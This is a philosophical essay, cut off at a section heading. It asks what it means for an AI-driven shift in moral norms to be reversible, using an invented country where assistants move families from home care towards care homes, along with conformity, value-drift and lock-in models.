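# Reversible moral change: being able to undo a norm, being able to reconsider it, and wanting to

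## Three questions about a changed moral norm

Within living memory, many societies have changed their moral rules on divorce, hitting children and smoking near other people. Philosophers have long asked whether such changes amount to progress. A separate question is what entitles anyone to change what a whole society approves of. One proposed answer is a reversibility condition, on which influence over a society's norms is legitimate only if the resulting change can be reversed. The question has become more pressing now that a few AI systems advise millions of people, though it applies equally to churches, broadcasters and governments. The difficulty is that "can be reversed" has at least three meanings.

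An invented example illustrates the three questions. In one country, nearly everyone holds that adult children should care for their ageing parents at home. Then most people get into the habit of asking one of a few AI assistants about family duties, such as whether to take in a widowed father, whether a sister is doing her share, or whether it is wrong even to look at care homes. The assistants tend to give similar answers, mentioning the strain on carers, the skill of professional nurses and the wish of many old people not to be a burden. Nobody lies or passes a law. Ten years later, most people place frail parents in institutions and sincerely think it right, and a son who keeps his mother at home has to explain himself. The example leaves open whether the old people are better off.

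One can ask three things about this country.

- Could the old norm be restored? Perhaps a subsidy, a law, a campaign or a change to the assistants would make home care once more the rule that most people follow and approve, within some period and at some cost.
- Could people still reconsider? They would need to know the case for home care, to be free to argue it in public, and to be able to act on it if it persuaded them.
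- Would anyone want to go back? Some people may miss the old norm, or would miss it if they thought the matter through.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. For example, a determined government might be able to bring back home care in a country where no citizen wanted it.

Ten years is quick for such a change but plausible. The spread of a norm, or its *diffusion*, often speeds up because more people have reason to adopt the norm as it becomes more common. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), a paper on the social standing of AI systems, draws on research into diffusion and notes that some norms stay the same for decades while others change quickly once adoption passes a tipping point. Evidence about the assistants' role is more limited. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a randomised experiment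 by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. It also cites work by Costello and colleagues (2024), in which short AI dialogues weakened conspiracy beliefs by 20% on average for at least two months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgements that were still present after 14 days. But these experiments measured changes in individuals, with a longest follow-up of about two months, whereas a norm depends on what people believe about one another over years. The shift in the example therefore remains a supposition.

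### What has to change for a norm to change

*The Rules We Live By* (Bicchieri 2006) gives an influential account of what a norm is. A rule *R* for a type of situation *S* is a social norm in a population *P* if a large enough part of *P* knows that *R* exists and applies in *S*, and prefers to follow it on condition that two expectations hold. The empirical expectation is that enough other people follow the rule. The normative expectation is that enough other people think one ought to follow it; some individuals comply only if they also believe that those others might reward or punish them. In these situations, people's interests conflict but everyone can gain from cooperation. Care for the old fits well enough, since each sibling might prefer that another did the nursing, but all of them gain from living in a society that does not abandon its elderly.

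Following a norm is conditional, so whether someone is following one depends on what she would do if she learnt that others had stopped, or no longer expected it of her. A daughter who nurses her father at home but would then look for a care home is following a norm. One who would go on nursing him has what Bicchieri calls a moral rule, which does not depend on what other people do or think. "Moral norm" here means a norm in Bicchieri's conditional sense that concerns right and wrong. The same practice can be a social norm for some people and a moral rule for their neighbours, and a country will usually contain both kinds of daughter. The second kind matters for what follows because she is likely to be still practising home care when the rest have given it up.

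*Diagnosing Norms*, the first chapter of Bicchieri's later book *Norms in the Wild*, sorts the relevant beliefs into four types by whether they are evaluative and whether they concern other people. The beliefs in the invented country fall into these types as follows.

| Type of belief | Before the assistants | Ten years on |
|---|---|---|
| Factual belief | "Father is safest at home." | "Father is safest with trained staff." |
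| Empirical expectation | "Most families keep their parents at home." | "Most families use a care home." |
| Personal normative belief | "I ought to look after him myself." | "I ought to find him a good home." |
| Normative expectation | "People would think badly of me if I sent him away." | "People would wonder why I kept him here." |

The table leaves out behaviour, which can change while most of the table stays the same. Suppose rents rise, flats shrink and families send their parents to institutions because they have no spare room, but feel ashamed of doing so. Their conduct has changed even though they still approve of the old practice. On Bicchieri's definition, the old norm survives as long as enough people would still prefer to follow it if they expected others to. Her example comes from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who repaired leaking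 roofs at night so that nobody could offer help and put them under an obligation. They did this because the norm of returning favours was still in force, even though an observer would rarely have seen anyone return one.

Approval is harder to observe than conduct, and people misjudge it. A practice can persist when most of those who follow it dislike it, because each takes general compliance as proof that the others believe in it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Bicchieri gives the veil as a possible case, since many women may privately see no duty to wear it while supposing that the rest do. The same could have happened in the invented country, with everyone praising care homes in public and grieving in private. But norm shift here means a change in which norm most of a society both follows and approves, and in the example the approval is sincere by stipulation. This makes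 the change harder to undo, because there is no pretence to expose.

The account also suggests how a few assistants could shift a norm when a thousand separate advisers might not. A norm rests largely on people's beliefs about their reference network, Bicchieri's term for the people whose conduct and opinion count for a given choice. She notes that television and magazines can start or change a practice partly because each viewer knows that others in her network are receiving the same message. Users of assistants that nearly everybody consults would have strong reason to expect this. A man who learns from one that many families now consider a care home can guess that his sister and his neighbours have read much the same thing, so his expectations about them change along with his own opinion. Bicchieri argues that outside pressure of any kind changes a norm only if it produces and coordinates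 a collective change in expectations.

### Legitimacy as a verdict on how values changed

Someone might object to what happened in the invented country because institutional care is bad for old people. They might also object that, whether or not such care is bad, the society should not have come to approve of it in that way. Only the second objection is about legitimacy. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann (2023) argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems increasingly affect which changes occur. She treats legitimacy as a property of procedure, much as political philosophers do when they discuss institutions.

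She keeps the result out of the verdict because a change of values also changes the standard for judging the result. Citizens at the start of the ten years would see the care homes as neglect, while the same people ten years later would see the old arrangement as exhausted carers doing badly what nurses do well. Each panel would be applying its own values, and it is hard to say what standpoint a neutral judge would take. This problem may be solvable, and many people think that some moral changes, such as the rejection of slavery, were improvements from any defensible standpoint. But one can ask how a change came about without first settling whether it was an improvement.

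Ammann makes the point with three imaginary people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert a jazz-loving friend has taken him to, but suspects that he is missing something of value. He spends weeks listening attentively, struggles at first, and slowly comes to hear what his friend hears. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and psychoactive drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no view on jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks what a video site shows next, offers a stream of videos about it. Some weeks later Finley is buying books and going to concerts. All three acquire the same harmless taste, so the difference between them must lie in how they acquired it. For Ammann, the difference is how far each person directed the process and could have corrected its course. On this account, Daniel's change is legitimate and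 Elsa's is illegitimate. Finley's has features of both, because nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't set out to find anything either, and the recommender served the company's income more than Finley's curiosity.

The invented country's case resembles Finley's. Unlike Finley, its people did ask for advice, but they asked about a father's fall or a quarrel with a sister and came away, over the years, with a different view of what families owe one another. The case also differs importantly from all three jazz cases because it involves a shared norm. Finley can stop liking jazz without anyone else changing, but a daughter who changes her mind about care homes cannot bring back the old norm by herself, since it consisted largely of what other people did and expected.

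Other writers use different criteria to judge the process of change. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats malign intent, or indifference to the interests of the person influenced, as one hallmark of impermissible influence. This criterion would rule out the cult's influence and perhaps the recommender's, but it hardly applies to a company that sincerely means well by the families it advises. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, focuses on the user instead. Its instructions for classifying conversations do not count a change as value distortion, however large it is, if it reflects "genuine moral learning", meaning that the user has reflected on the AI's perspective, adopted it thoughtfully and feels that the new view represents her own values. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) likewise separates legitimate from illegitimate changes of preference in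 discussing which of them an AI system should follow.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, hold that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not bad in itself, and propose limits on how a system may change a person. One limit is reflective endorsement, which requires that the person, judging by the preferences she ends up with, not wish that some readily available alternative had happened instead. Elsa would easily pass that test, because the cult gave her the preferences she judges with. Kanwal and Tran therefore want bounds on manipulation as well. Approval is weak evidence that an influence was legitimate when the influence itself produced the approval, and in the invented country nearly everyone now approves.

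Ammann judges the legitimacy of moral change by its process, and she accepts that it would therefore be illegitimate to press a button that made every human being peaceful, unless the button worked through a process that people could direct. Anyone who thinks the button is obviously worth pressing will regard legitimacy as one consideration among several. That position is coherent, but it leaves open what legitimacy requires.

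### The condition in general form

Under the reversibility condition, an influence on a society's norms is legitimate only if the resulting norm shift is reversible. Reversibility is necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient, because a cult that drugs its members influences them illegitimately even if they could all recover within a month.

The condition can fit the idea that legitimacy concerns process, even though it applies to the situation after the change, because it concerns which options the influence has left open rather than whether the new norm is good. Someone who detests care homes and someone who admires them could agree about whether the country can still reverse the change.

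The reason for the condition is that whoever shifts a norm may be wrong. The companies behind the assistants may have misread the evidence on how old people fare in institutions, or given too little weight to something the evidence does not measure. They may also have been right at the time and become wrong later. The model built by Tomašev and colleagues shows how this could go unnoticed. Each simulated person has a list of values, *V*, and some list *E* would serve people best under current conditions. *E* drifts, and sometimes jumps. How well a person does falls with the distance between *V* and *E*, as exp(−β‖*V* − *E*‖²), where β sets how severe the penalty is. The probability that she relies on her assistant is exp(−γ‖*V* − *M*‖²), where *M* is the assistant's picture of her values and γ sets how quickly disagreement puts her off. Because the second formula does not include *E*, she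 and her assistant can go on agreeing, and she can go on relying on it, while *V* and *M* both get further from *E*. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

The trap follows from how they chose to model trust, so it is a precisely described possibility, not a finding about real users. They also don't claim that the values with the highest payoffs are the morally right ones. In the invented country, the trap could look like this: some years after the shift, care homes run short of staff and conditions decline, while families and assistants continue to reassure each other that a home is the responsible choice.

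That argument from error does not favour the old norm. Home care may itself have been the mistake, and generations of people may have kept it going because each supposed that the others believed in it. Ammann warns against both causing changes of value illegitimately and preventing legitimate ones. A reversibility condition that in effect banned change would prevent illegitimate changes, but it would prevent legitimate ones too.

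The condition's demands on the companies depend on how one reads "reversible". If it means that the old norm could be restored, the companies would have to ensure that some feasible measure could bring home care back, whatever people now thought of it. If it means that people can reconsider, the companies would have to keep the public aware of the reasons for home care and leave families able to act on them. If it means that somebody would want to go back, the companies could decently do little to comply, because meeting the condition would depend on whether anyone in the country still missed the old arrangement.

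## Causal reversibility: what it takes to restore a norm

Read most literally, the reversibility condition requires only that some available action would restore the old norm. Citizens' opinions about restoring it matter only so far as they make the action harder to carry out. The environmental ethicist Holmes Rolston III proposed a similar maxim for nature, that people should not disturb an ecosystem "so that we cannot, if we later wish, put it back as it was". The maxim leaves open who "we" are, how much later the wish may come, how much sacrifice restoration may require, and which past state counts.

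### Four terms that a claim of reversibility leaves out

Scientists often leave these questions open too. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 91 articles from 1997 to 2023 that relied substantially on one of the two concepts. Only 23, about a quarter, defined it. Buhr and colleagues distinguish changes that are irreversible on some scale that matters to people from changes that can't be reversed at all. The melting of glaciers is irreversible in the first, relative sense, since they may grow back over geological time, while the extinction of a species is irreversible in the second, categorical sense.

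Categorical irreversibility must be rare among norms, because they consist of conduct and beliefs that people could in principle take up again after centuries. It might occur where a practice depended on something now lost, such as knowledge of a rite that nobody wrote down. Most claims that a norm shift can't be undone are therefore relative, and need to specify what they are relative to.

Some of those terms involve value judgements. Manson (2007), in *The Concept of Irreversibility*, distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks of each what it applies to and whether it only describes or also evaluates. For example (these cases are not Manson's), milk does not separate from coffee, a surgeon cannot regrow a hand, and a city could remove its motorway, but few voters would pay for it. Most norm shifts resemble the motorway, so whether one counts as irreversible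 depends partly on how much effort and sacrifice it is reasonable to expect.

A norm shift is causally reversible if a named agent can take an action that would restore a stated earlier norm within a stated time and at no more than a stated cost.

The earlier norm is hard to specify. The version in force just before the assistants arrived might have been stricter on daughters than the version a generation before, and the country would have changed in ten years even without assistants. Buhr and colleagues quote a definition by the climate scientists Schwinger and colleagues (2022), which compares the climate after a temporary excess of emissions with a simulated climate that never had the excess. It calls a feature reversible if the two end up alike within normal variation. For norms, this means restoring the norm people would now follow had the influence not occurred. That baseline is fairer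 to the companies because it doesn't hold them responsible for changes they did not cause, but no one can observe it. Restoring either norm would not bring back the ten years themselves. Sunstein (2010) remarks in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs one way.

The agent matters because the same change can be reversible for one party and not for another, a possibility that Pols and Romijn include in their general notion of irreversibility in *Irreversible Social Change*. A government might bring home care back with a subsidy, and the companies might do so by altering what their assistants emphasise, but no single family could. When someone says "we can always change it back", the "we" may include none of the people affected.

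The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, has used two standards for how long recovery may take before a change counts as irreversible. In its fifth assessment report, a change was irreversible if natural recovery would take substantially longer than the change had taken. In its sixth, recovery time was instead compared with the time scale of interest. The shift away from home care took ten years. If a return would take twelve, the shift is reversible by the fifth report's standard. By the sixth report's, it is reversible for a government that plans for fifty years but irreversible for a woman of 85 who wants to die at home. Both standards concern recovery by natural processes, whereas causal reversibility allows deliberate action, so a norm that would never return by itself may still return if someone pays to restore it.

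The cost of restoring a norm needs a limit, because a sufficiently ruthless state could restore almost any rule by closing every care home and fining families who complained. Without a limit, nearly every norm shift would meet the condition. Buhr and colleagues cite ecologists who observe that reversibility often depends on costs and public support, and others for whom "irreversible" can reflect a decision that reversal would be too expensive. Public support affects the cost here too, since a measure that most citizens resent will need more money or more force.

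### Restoring conduct and restoring reasons

Suppose the government of the invented country pays a generous wage to anyone who nurses a parent at home, and within three years most families do so. This restores the old behaviour, but whether it restores the old norm depends on why families do it. If they would stop when the payments stopped, whatever they expected of one another, they are responding to an incentive. In Bicchieri's terms, the old norm existed only if families preferred home care on condition that enough others practised it and thought it right.

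A subsidy might still restore the norm by stages. Once most neighbours nurse their parents, people come to expect that others will do so, which is the empirical expectation. Some will then begin to think less of families who do not, and others will notice. After that, the payment could end without undoing the change. Alternatively, everyone could learn from the payment that home care is a job, which they may decline like any other, and the normative expectation would never form. The definition of a norm does not determine which would happen.

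People may follow a fully restored norm for new reasons. Before the assistants, a daughter may have nursed her father out of gratitude, religious duty, fear of gossip or the lack of any decent alternative. Thirty years later, her own daughter may do the same work because she has read about understaffed institutions. Most people again provide home care and approve of it, so the shift has been reversed by the definition above. But someone who valued the gratitude may feel that the important part has not returned.

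Requiring the old reasons to return as well would be too strict, because some of them rested on ignorance. In the first section's table of beliefs, people moved from "Father is safest at home" to "Father is safest with trained staff". If the second belief is true of some illnesses, people could return to the first only by forgetting something they know or by being misled. Causal reversibility should therefore require the norm to return with its expectations and approval, whether or not the old reasons return too. Those reasons still matter for reconsidering the norm, which people can do even if nobody acts on them any more.

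### A norm that outlasts its cause

Many norms will not return when the influence that displaced them stops. This is because of hysteresis, which means that a change persists after its cause has gone and undoing it takes a push the other way. So a norm's failure to return by itself does not show that the change is irreversible. A small invented model shows how hysteresis arises.

Let *x* be the share of the population that follows the new norm, from 0 to 1. Let the advantage to each person of following the new norm rather than the old one be

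*h* + *J*(2*x* − 1).

*J*, which is 2 throughout, measures the pull of conformity. This pull favours the new norm when more than half the population follows it and works against it when less than half does. *h* is an outside push, such as advice, a subsidy or a law, and is negative if it favours the old norm. People follow whichever norm has the advantage.

| Outside push *h* | Advantage of the new norm if nobody yet follows it | Advantage if everybody already does | Share at which people tip towards it |
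|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 2 | 50% |
| 1 | −1 | 3 | 25% |
| 2.1 | 0.1 | 4.1 | 0% |
| −1 | −3 | 1 | 75% |
| −2.1 | −4.1 | −0.1 | never |

At first, everyone practises home care and there is no push (*h* = 0). The assistants' advice raises *h* to 1, but no family switches, because a family that switched alone would still be worse off. At *h* = 2.1, even the first family to switch gains, and soon everyone uses care homes. When the advice stops and *h* returns to 0, each family still gains 2 by staying with care homes, because everyone else uses them. A counter-campaign that lowers *h* to −1 also fails. Home care returns only if *h* is pushed below −2.

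On the climate scientist Tim Lenton's (2014) definition, which Buhr and colleagues reproduce, this shift is irreversible because restoring the original state takes a larger change than removing what caused the shift. On the definition used here, it is reversible if some agent can supply a push below −2 without too great a sacrifice. Both descriptions are correct, so it helps to state the definition before arguing about whether the shift is reversible. In the model, watching the country is a poor test of reversibility, because a society practising home care and one practising institutional care both look settled at any push between −2 and 2, and we can't see how much effort it would take to move either one. Climate researchers face the same problem. Rosier and colleagues (2021), whom the review also quotes, say that one generally cannot tell whether a system has passed a tipping point without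 reversing the pressure on it, unless one already knows the system well.

A campaigner can also restore the norm without a subsidy large enough to change everyone's choice by itself. The last column gives the share using care homes at which people tip. With a modest subsidy (*h* = −1), that share is 75%, so if she persuaded just over a quarter of the population to return to home care together, the others would follow. Neither the subsidy nor the coordinated change of expectations would be enough alone.

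People who practise home care as a personal moral rule, whatever others do, make the old norm easier to restore. Suppose they are a fifth of the population. The new norm can then reach at most 80%, and the advantage that keeps everyone else following it is *h* + 1.2 instead of *h* + 2, so a push just below −1.2 is enough to reverse it. They did not make the original change any harder, since the first conforming family to switch still needed a push above 2. By this arithmetic, a committed minority that failed to prevent a change can still considerably help a society that may later want to undo it.

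The sharp jumps occur because the example treats everyone else as identical. Real people differ in how many others must move before they do, which is the starting point of the threshold models popularized by the sociologist Mark Granovetter. If private leanings varied evenly by more than 2 either side of the average, with *J* still at 2, each level of push would have a single resting share, and removing the push would undo the shift. Hysteresis therefore requires conformity to be strong relative to the differences between people. That is plausible for a duty that neighbours can see and discuss, and less so for one that families perform in private, but the example includes no measurements of either.

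### Assistants that hold people to their past values

In this invented model, other people hold the new norm in place, but an assistant could do so too. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind model assistants that pull users towards a record of the users' own past values. As before, *V* is a person's values, *E* is the values that would serve her best, and *M* is the assistant's picture of her values.

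At each step the assistant moves its picture a fraction *k* of the way towards her present values. She in turn moves a fraction *w* of the way towards *E*, because experience teaches her what works, and a fraction *a* of the way towards *M*, because the advice she gets reflects the old picture. Tomašev and colleagues call *a* "alignment strength" and acknowledge that the usage is not standard; it measures how strongly the assistant's influence pulls her towards its record. Their full model adds the influence of neighbours and small random changes. Without these, the rules are

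*M*(*t*+1) = *M*(*t*) + *k*(*V*(*t*) − *M*(*t*)),

*V*(*t*+1) = *V*(*t*) + *a*(*M*(*t*) − *V*(*t*)) + *w*(*E*(*t*) − *V*(*t*)).

Suppose conditions change steadily, so that *E* moves by *v* at every step. After a while the person and the record also move by *v* per step, each at a fixed distance behind. For the record to move by *v*, *k*(*V* − *M*) must equal *v*, so it trails her by *v*/*k*. For her to move by *v*, the pull of experience must supply *v* and also cancel the drag of the record, which is *a* times *v*/*k*. Hence *w*(*E* − *V*) = *v* + *av*/*k*, and her lag is

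*E* − *V* = (*v*/*w*)(1 + *a*/*k*).

Tomašev and colleagues reach the same expression from a continuous-time version of the model. Without an assistant, the lag is *v*/*w*, and an assistant with *a* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.05 makes it five times as long. At their default learning rate of 0.05, a person holds the values that suited conditions 20 steps ago without an assistant and 100 steps ago with this one. They do not state how many days or years a step represents.

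The distance between the person and her assistant, *v*/*k*, does not depend on *a*. An assistant that drags harder leaves her further behind events but no further from the assistant, and in this model only her distance from the assistant determines how much she relies on it. At the default drift of 0.002 per step and the default sensitivity to disagreement, she would keep using the assistant just described more than 99% of the time, so the trust trap persists even while the assistant is slowing her down.

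If conditions change once and then stay fixed, and the assistant never updates (*k* = 0), the user stops partway, where the pull of the unchanging record balances the pull of experience. With *a* = 0.2 and *w* = 0.05, she covers only a fifth of the distance to *E* and stays there for as long as the arrangement lasts. If *k* is even slightly above zero, the record follows her, its pull fades and she eventually reaches *E*. Tomašev and colleagues also observe that, in a static environment, the assistant's pull vanishes once it has caught up with the user. How long she takes depends heavily on *k*. The table uses the continuous-time version, with *a* = 0.2 and *w* = 0.05. Recovery time is the number of steps in which the slowest part of the remaining gap shrinks by about 63%.

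| Assistant's updating rate *k* | Lag behind steady change, compared with no assistant | Recovery time after a single change |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 1 | 20 steps |
| 0.2 | 2 times | 43 steps |
| 0.05 | 5 times | 117 steps |
| 0.005 | 41 times | about 1,000 steps |
| 0 | no steady lag; the gap keeps growing | never closes |

In this model, lock-in is only a delay, except where the assistant never learns. That distinction matters less near the bottom of the table, because a person who needs a thousand steps to catch up never will if her life lasts five hundred. The IPCC's later criterion would count that case as irreversible on the time scale of interest.

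The simulations by Tomašev and colleagues, which by default have 1,000 people with assistants and values in 60 dimensions, behave much as the equations suggest. Recovery after a sudden change of conditions took longer when alignment was stronger, and recovery time rose sharply where alignment strength exceeded 0.25 and the updating rate was below 0.1. In one run, an extreme change came at step 30 of 150. People with weak alignment (0.1) recovered quickly, while those with strong alignment (0.5) kept using their assistants heavily, and Tomašev and colleagues describe them as trapped. If the run's other settings were the defaults, the equations give the strongly aligned group a recovery time of about 130 steps. Only 120 steps remained after the change, so the run ended too early to show whether this group was trapped or recovering slowly.

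The model applies to the care homes only after the norm has changed, because the assistants there began by moving people towards something new, whereas the modelled ones resist any change. Once the assistants have ten years of conversations in which their users favoured institutions, a campaign for home care has to contend with advice fitted to those conversations. The assistants can then slow the removal of a norm they helped install, without any company intending it.

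Tomašev and colleagues simulate a remedy that works within their model, an assistant whose pull weakens when its user falls far behind conditions and returns when she catches up. The assistant also has to update its record faster, because if the record is still out of date when the pull returns, it drags her back. The remedy depends on the distance between *V* and *E*, which no company can observe, and they accept that a real system would need substitute signals. They also concede that the model assumes values should follow every change in *E*. If conditions rewarded the erosion of human rights protections, an assistant that held people to their older values might be helping them.

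The two models also predict different outcomes when the cause is removed. In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, neighbours pull each other towards their average, and with a single fixed *E* for everybody, the population has one resting point. When the assistants are switched off, people move towards it at their own pace. The conformity model has two resting points, so the population can stay where it is after the push stops. Predicting whether a norm shift will reverse once the assistants change therefore first requires knowing how far people hold the norm because others do.

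In an extension of the model, *E* follows the population's average values at a rate that represents how responsive institutions are. If that rate equals the learning rate, conditions advance at half the speed they otherwise would, or at a sixth when *a*/*k* = 4. In the invented country, a legislature that followed public opinion would be slow to fund home care even after the case for it had become strong, and without the funding, people would have less reason to change their minds.

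### When the preferences behind a norm become scarce

Every model so far assumes that a society is made up of the same people throughout. But norms also depend on what kinds of people a society contains, and an influence can change that mix. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) describes a case in which a tool that promotes good conduct gradually reduces the number of people who want it.

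Two people play a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Some people are selfish. The rest are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation by an extra 3 points and will cooperate if they think the other person is at least 50% likely to do so. Nobody knows anyone else's type. If conditional cooperators make up less than half the population, they all defect for fear of exploitation, so their behavior doesn't reveal that they prefer mutual cooperation.

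Now suppose everyone acts through an AI agent and chooses between a "moral" agent, which can only cooperate, and one that leaves its user free. Each side sees which kind the other has chosen. When a conditional cooperator chooses the moral agent, other conditional cooperators respond by cooperating, but selfish people exploit her commitment. Suppose conditional cooperators are 40% of the population. By Ao and Wu's formulas, 70% of them adopt the moral agent, and conditional cooperators then earn on average about 1.3 points per meeting, against 2.1 for the selfish. The model assumes that higher-earning preferences spread, so the conditional cooperators' share falls. By the time it reaches one sixth, the moral agent no longer benefits even them, and adoption has fallen to zero.

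Cooperative preferences do not recover once people stop using the moral agent. Everyone now defects and both types earn the same 1 point, so the share of cooperative people stays at one sixth. That share would have stayed at 40% if the moral agent had never existed. Restoring it would take some outside process, such as schooling, that made cooperative people more common. It would also require withdrawing the moral agent altogether, because demand for it returns whenever the share rises above one sixth, and the erosion starts again.

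The erosion is permanent partly because of how Ao and Wu built the model. In every equilibrium they consider, selfish people do at least as well as the others, so nothing in the model can raise the cooperative share. In real societies, parents, religions and friendships may raise it. Ao and Wu do test other assumptions. The erosion stops at a higher share if people sometimes fail to see which agent the other uses. It stops at a lower share if the moral agent occasionally lets its user defect, because the slightly unreliable agent stays attractive for longer. If people can refuse to deal with users of unrestricted agents, there is an equilibrium in which everybody adopts the moral agent and the erosion stops. There are also equilibria in which it continues, and the theory does not predict which one a society would reach.

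Ao and Wu stress that no individual in their model becomes less moral; only the share of each type changes. The invented country has a similar weak point in the daughters who nurse their parents whatever others do. Their share of the population could fall from 20% to 5%, without any daughter changing her convictions, if their children grow up in a society where nobody admires what they did. The push needed to restore home care would then rise from 1.2 to 1.8 in the conformity model.

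### How long the way back stays open

A moral shift that people could reverse today may not be reversible in twenty years. The philosopher William MacAskill describes an extreme version in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025). He imagines a world government whose leaders can very probably hold power for ten years. They use that time to make another twenty years very likely, then use those twenty to secure forty more. A group that can continue in this way has reached what he calls "lock-in escape velocity", without first needing a method for staying in power permanently.

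The claim holds even if the leaders might lose power. Suppose they run a 10% risk of losing it in the first ten years, 5% in the next twenty, 2.5% in the forty after that, and so on, with each period twice as long as the last and the risk half as large. The chance that they never lose power is about 81%. If the risk instead stays at 10% per period, they are certain to lose power eventually, but they still have a 35% chance of holding it after some ten thousand years. The case with halving risk is lock-in on MacAskill's broad understanding, which covers rulers who could change course but won't.

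MacAskill applies the idea to norms too. The world might at first commit to only a few minimal moral norms, which could gradually lead to much more thorough lock-in, and the point of no return might come well before any technology for permanent control existed. His argument relies on people who want to entrench themselves and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do almost any intellectual work and would eventually let them enforce their rules indefinitely. The invented country has neither. Its companies want customers, and a rival or a new government could still change the advice.

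Yet reversal can become more expensive without anybody planning it. In year ten, the invented country still has spare rooms, a few experienced home nurses and a fifth of its people who never accepted the change. By year thirty, builders may have stopped including the rooms, the nurses may have retired, and those who never accepted the change may have shrunk to a twentieth of the population. A subsidy that would have restored home care in year ten could then fail, even if most people followed the same norm in both years and the assistants gave the same advice. A claim that the shift is causally reversible must therefore specify a date as well as an agent, a baseline, a time limit and a price, and anyone relying on it would have to recheck it over time.

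## Retained capacity: the reasons and freedom to reconsider

A moral change is reversible in the sense of retained capacity if the society still has the reasons, skills, freedom and institutions it needs to reconsider the norm and act on the result. People who want moral change to be reversible often mean that a society that has changed its mind should be able to change it again for good reasons. Causal reversibility requires less. A shift from home care to care homes would be causally reversible if a government with enough money and patience could bring home care back, even if nobody remembered why it had once seemed right and citizens had as little say in undoing the shift as in starting it. Reconsidering a norm need not lead back to the old one. A country that reopened the question of care homes every ten years and decided each time to keep them would have the capacity in full.

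### Four parts that can fail separately

To reconsider a norm, people need access to the arguments for the old one, the skill to weigh those arguments without relying on the source of the change, freedom to dissent without serious penalty, and institutions that can turn a changed judgement into changed practice. Four versions of the invented country show that any one of these can be missing while the others are in place.

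People can lose access to the reasons for an old norm while remaining free to return to it. People used to argue for home care by saying, for example, that the old sleep better in their own beds, or that children owe it to their parents to care for them in person. Thirty years on, families have stopped making these arguments, and the assistants, which mostly discuss safety and strain, rarely raise them. Citizens still judge sensibly, argue freely and have a responsive parliament, but nobody under forty has heard the case for home care, so nobody thinks of reopening the question.

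People can lose the skill of judging the old arguments even though every library has them and the assistants will list them on request. When a daughter wonders which side is stronger, she asks the assistant and accepts its answer. If it has misjudged the matter, she has no way to find out. She needs at least one adviser who is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the assistant. She doesn't have to reason alone, since everybody relies on doctors, sisters and priests for most judgements.

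People can also know the case against a norm, weigh it well and still be afraid to speak. Suppose social workers treat a frail parent at home as a sign of neglect, and employers pass over anyone known to be nursing one. Parliament could pass a home-nursing law within weeks if somebody dared to propose it. The penalty for speaking or acting against a norm has to be serious to count as a loss of freedom. Nearly every norm carries some penalty, and if raised eyebrows were enough, hardly any society could reconsider its norms. A son who has to explain why he keeps his mother at home faces an ordinary penalty, which is much milder than losing his job over it.

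In the last version, most citizens have concluded, freely and for good reasons, that home care was better, but nothing changes. Employers give no leave for nursing, the colleges that trained home nurses have closed, and no election or public inquiry addresses the subject, so each family that has changed its mind thinks it is alone. That belief is much of what prevents change, because a norm rests on what people expect of one another. In the previous section's conformity model, 49% of the population could adopt home care as a personal rule and, without an outside push, the other 51% would still find care homes the better choice.

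### Knowing only one side

The classic account of what people lose when nobody contests an opinion is the second chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Besides his better-known argument that a silenced opinion may be true, Mill argues that even a correct opinion becomes a "dead dogma" if people never hear it challenged. They can't defend it against even a superficial objection, and in time they forget much of what it means. Mill writes, "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." He argues that someone who can't say what the other side's reasons are has no ground for preferring either opinion, and would be rational to suspend judgement.

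Mill thinks people need to hear an opponent's arguments from those who believe them and do their utmost to defend them. Hearing them from one's own teachers, who present them together with the refutation, isn't enough. An assistant that supplies a paragraph in favour of home care, followed by what nurses would reply, resembles those teachers, whereas a neighbour who gave up her job to nurse her mother, and would do it again, would meet Mill's standard.

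Mill did not think that a society must keep people in error so that others can argue with them. He thought more doctrines would become settled as humanity improved, which he considered a gain with a drawback. Where real opponents had disappeared, he wanted teachers to find a substitute, "some contrivance" that would press the difficulties on a learner as a determined dissenter would. His examples were Socrates' questioning and the disputations of medieval universities. An AI assistant could serve this purpose and reach more people than Socrates did. It would have to argue for home care as convincingly as an advocate would, and a company that considers care homes the sensible choice may see little reason to build that.

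The old arguments for home care also matter to people who can see for themselves how care homes work. Mill attributes whatever reliability human judgement has to people's ability to correct their errors. He says this takes both discussion and experience, because few facts are clear without interpretation. If care home residents decline quickly in their first winter, for example, families may put this down to age unless somebody suggests that it comes from losing familiar company, as defenders of home care had always predicted.

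So high a standard is hard to use here, because by Mill's own estimate ninety-nine in a hundred educated men could not meet it. The invented country would also have failed it before the assistants arrived, when families nursed their parents at home without ever having heard a serious case for institutions. The assistants gave them that case. We therefore have to decide whether "retained" means that the society is at least as able to reconsider as it was before the influence, or that its ability is above some fixed minimum. Comparing the society with its earlier self is fairer to the companies, because it doesn't blame them for ignorance that was already there. But it is a poor test of whether the country could now catch a mistake, because a society that was closed before and is equally closed now would pass.

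### What liberal philosophers mean by revising

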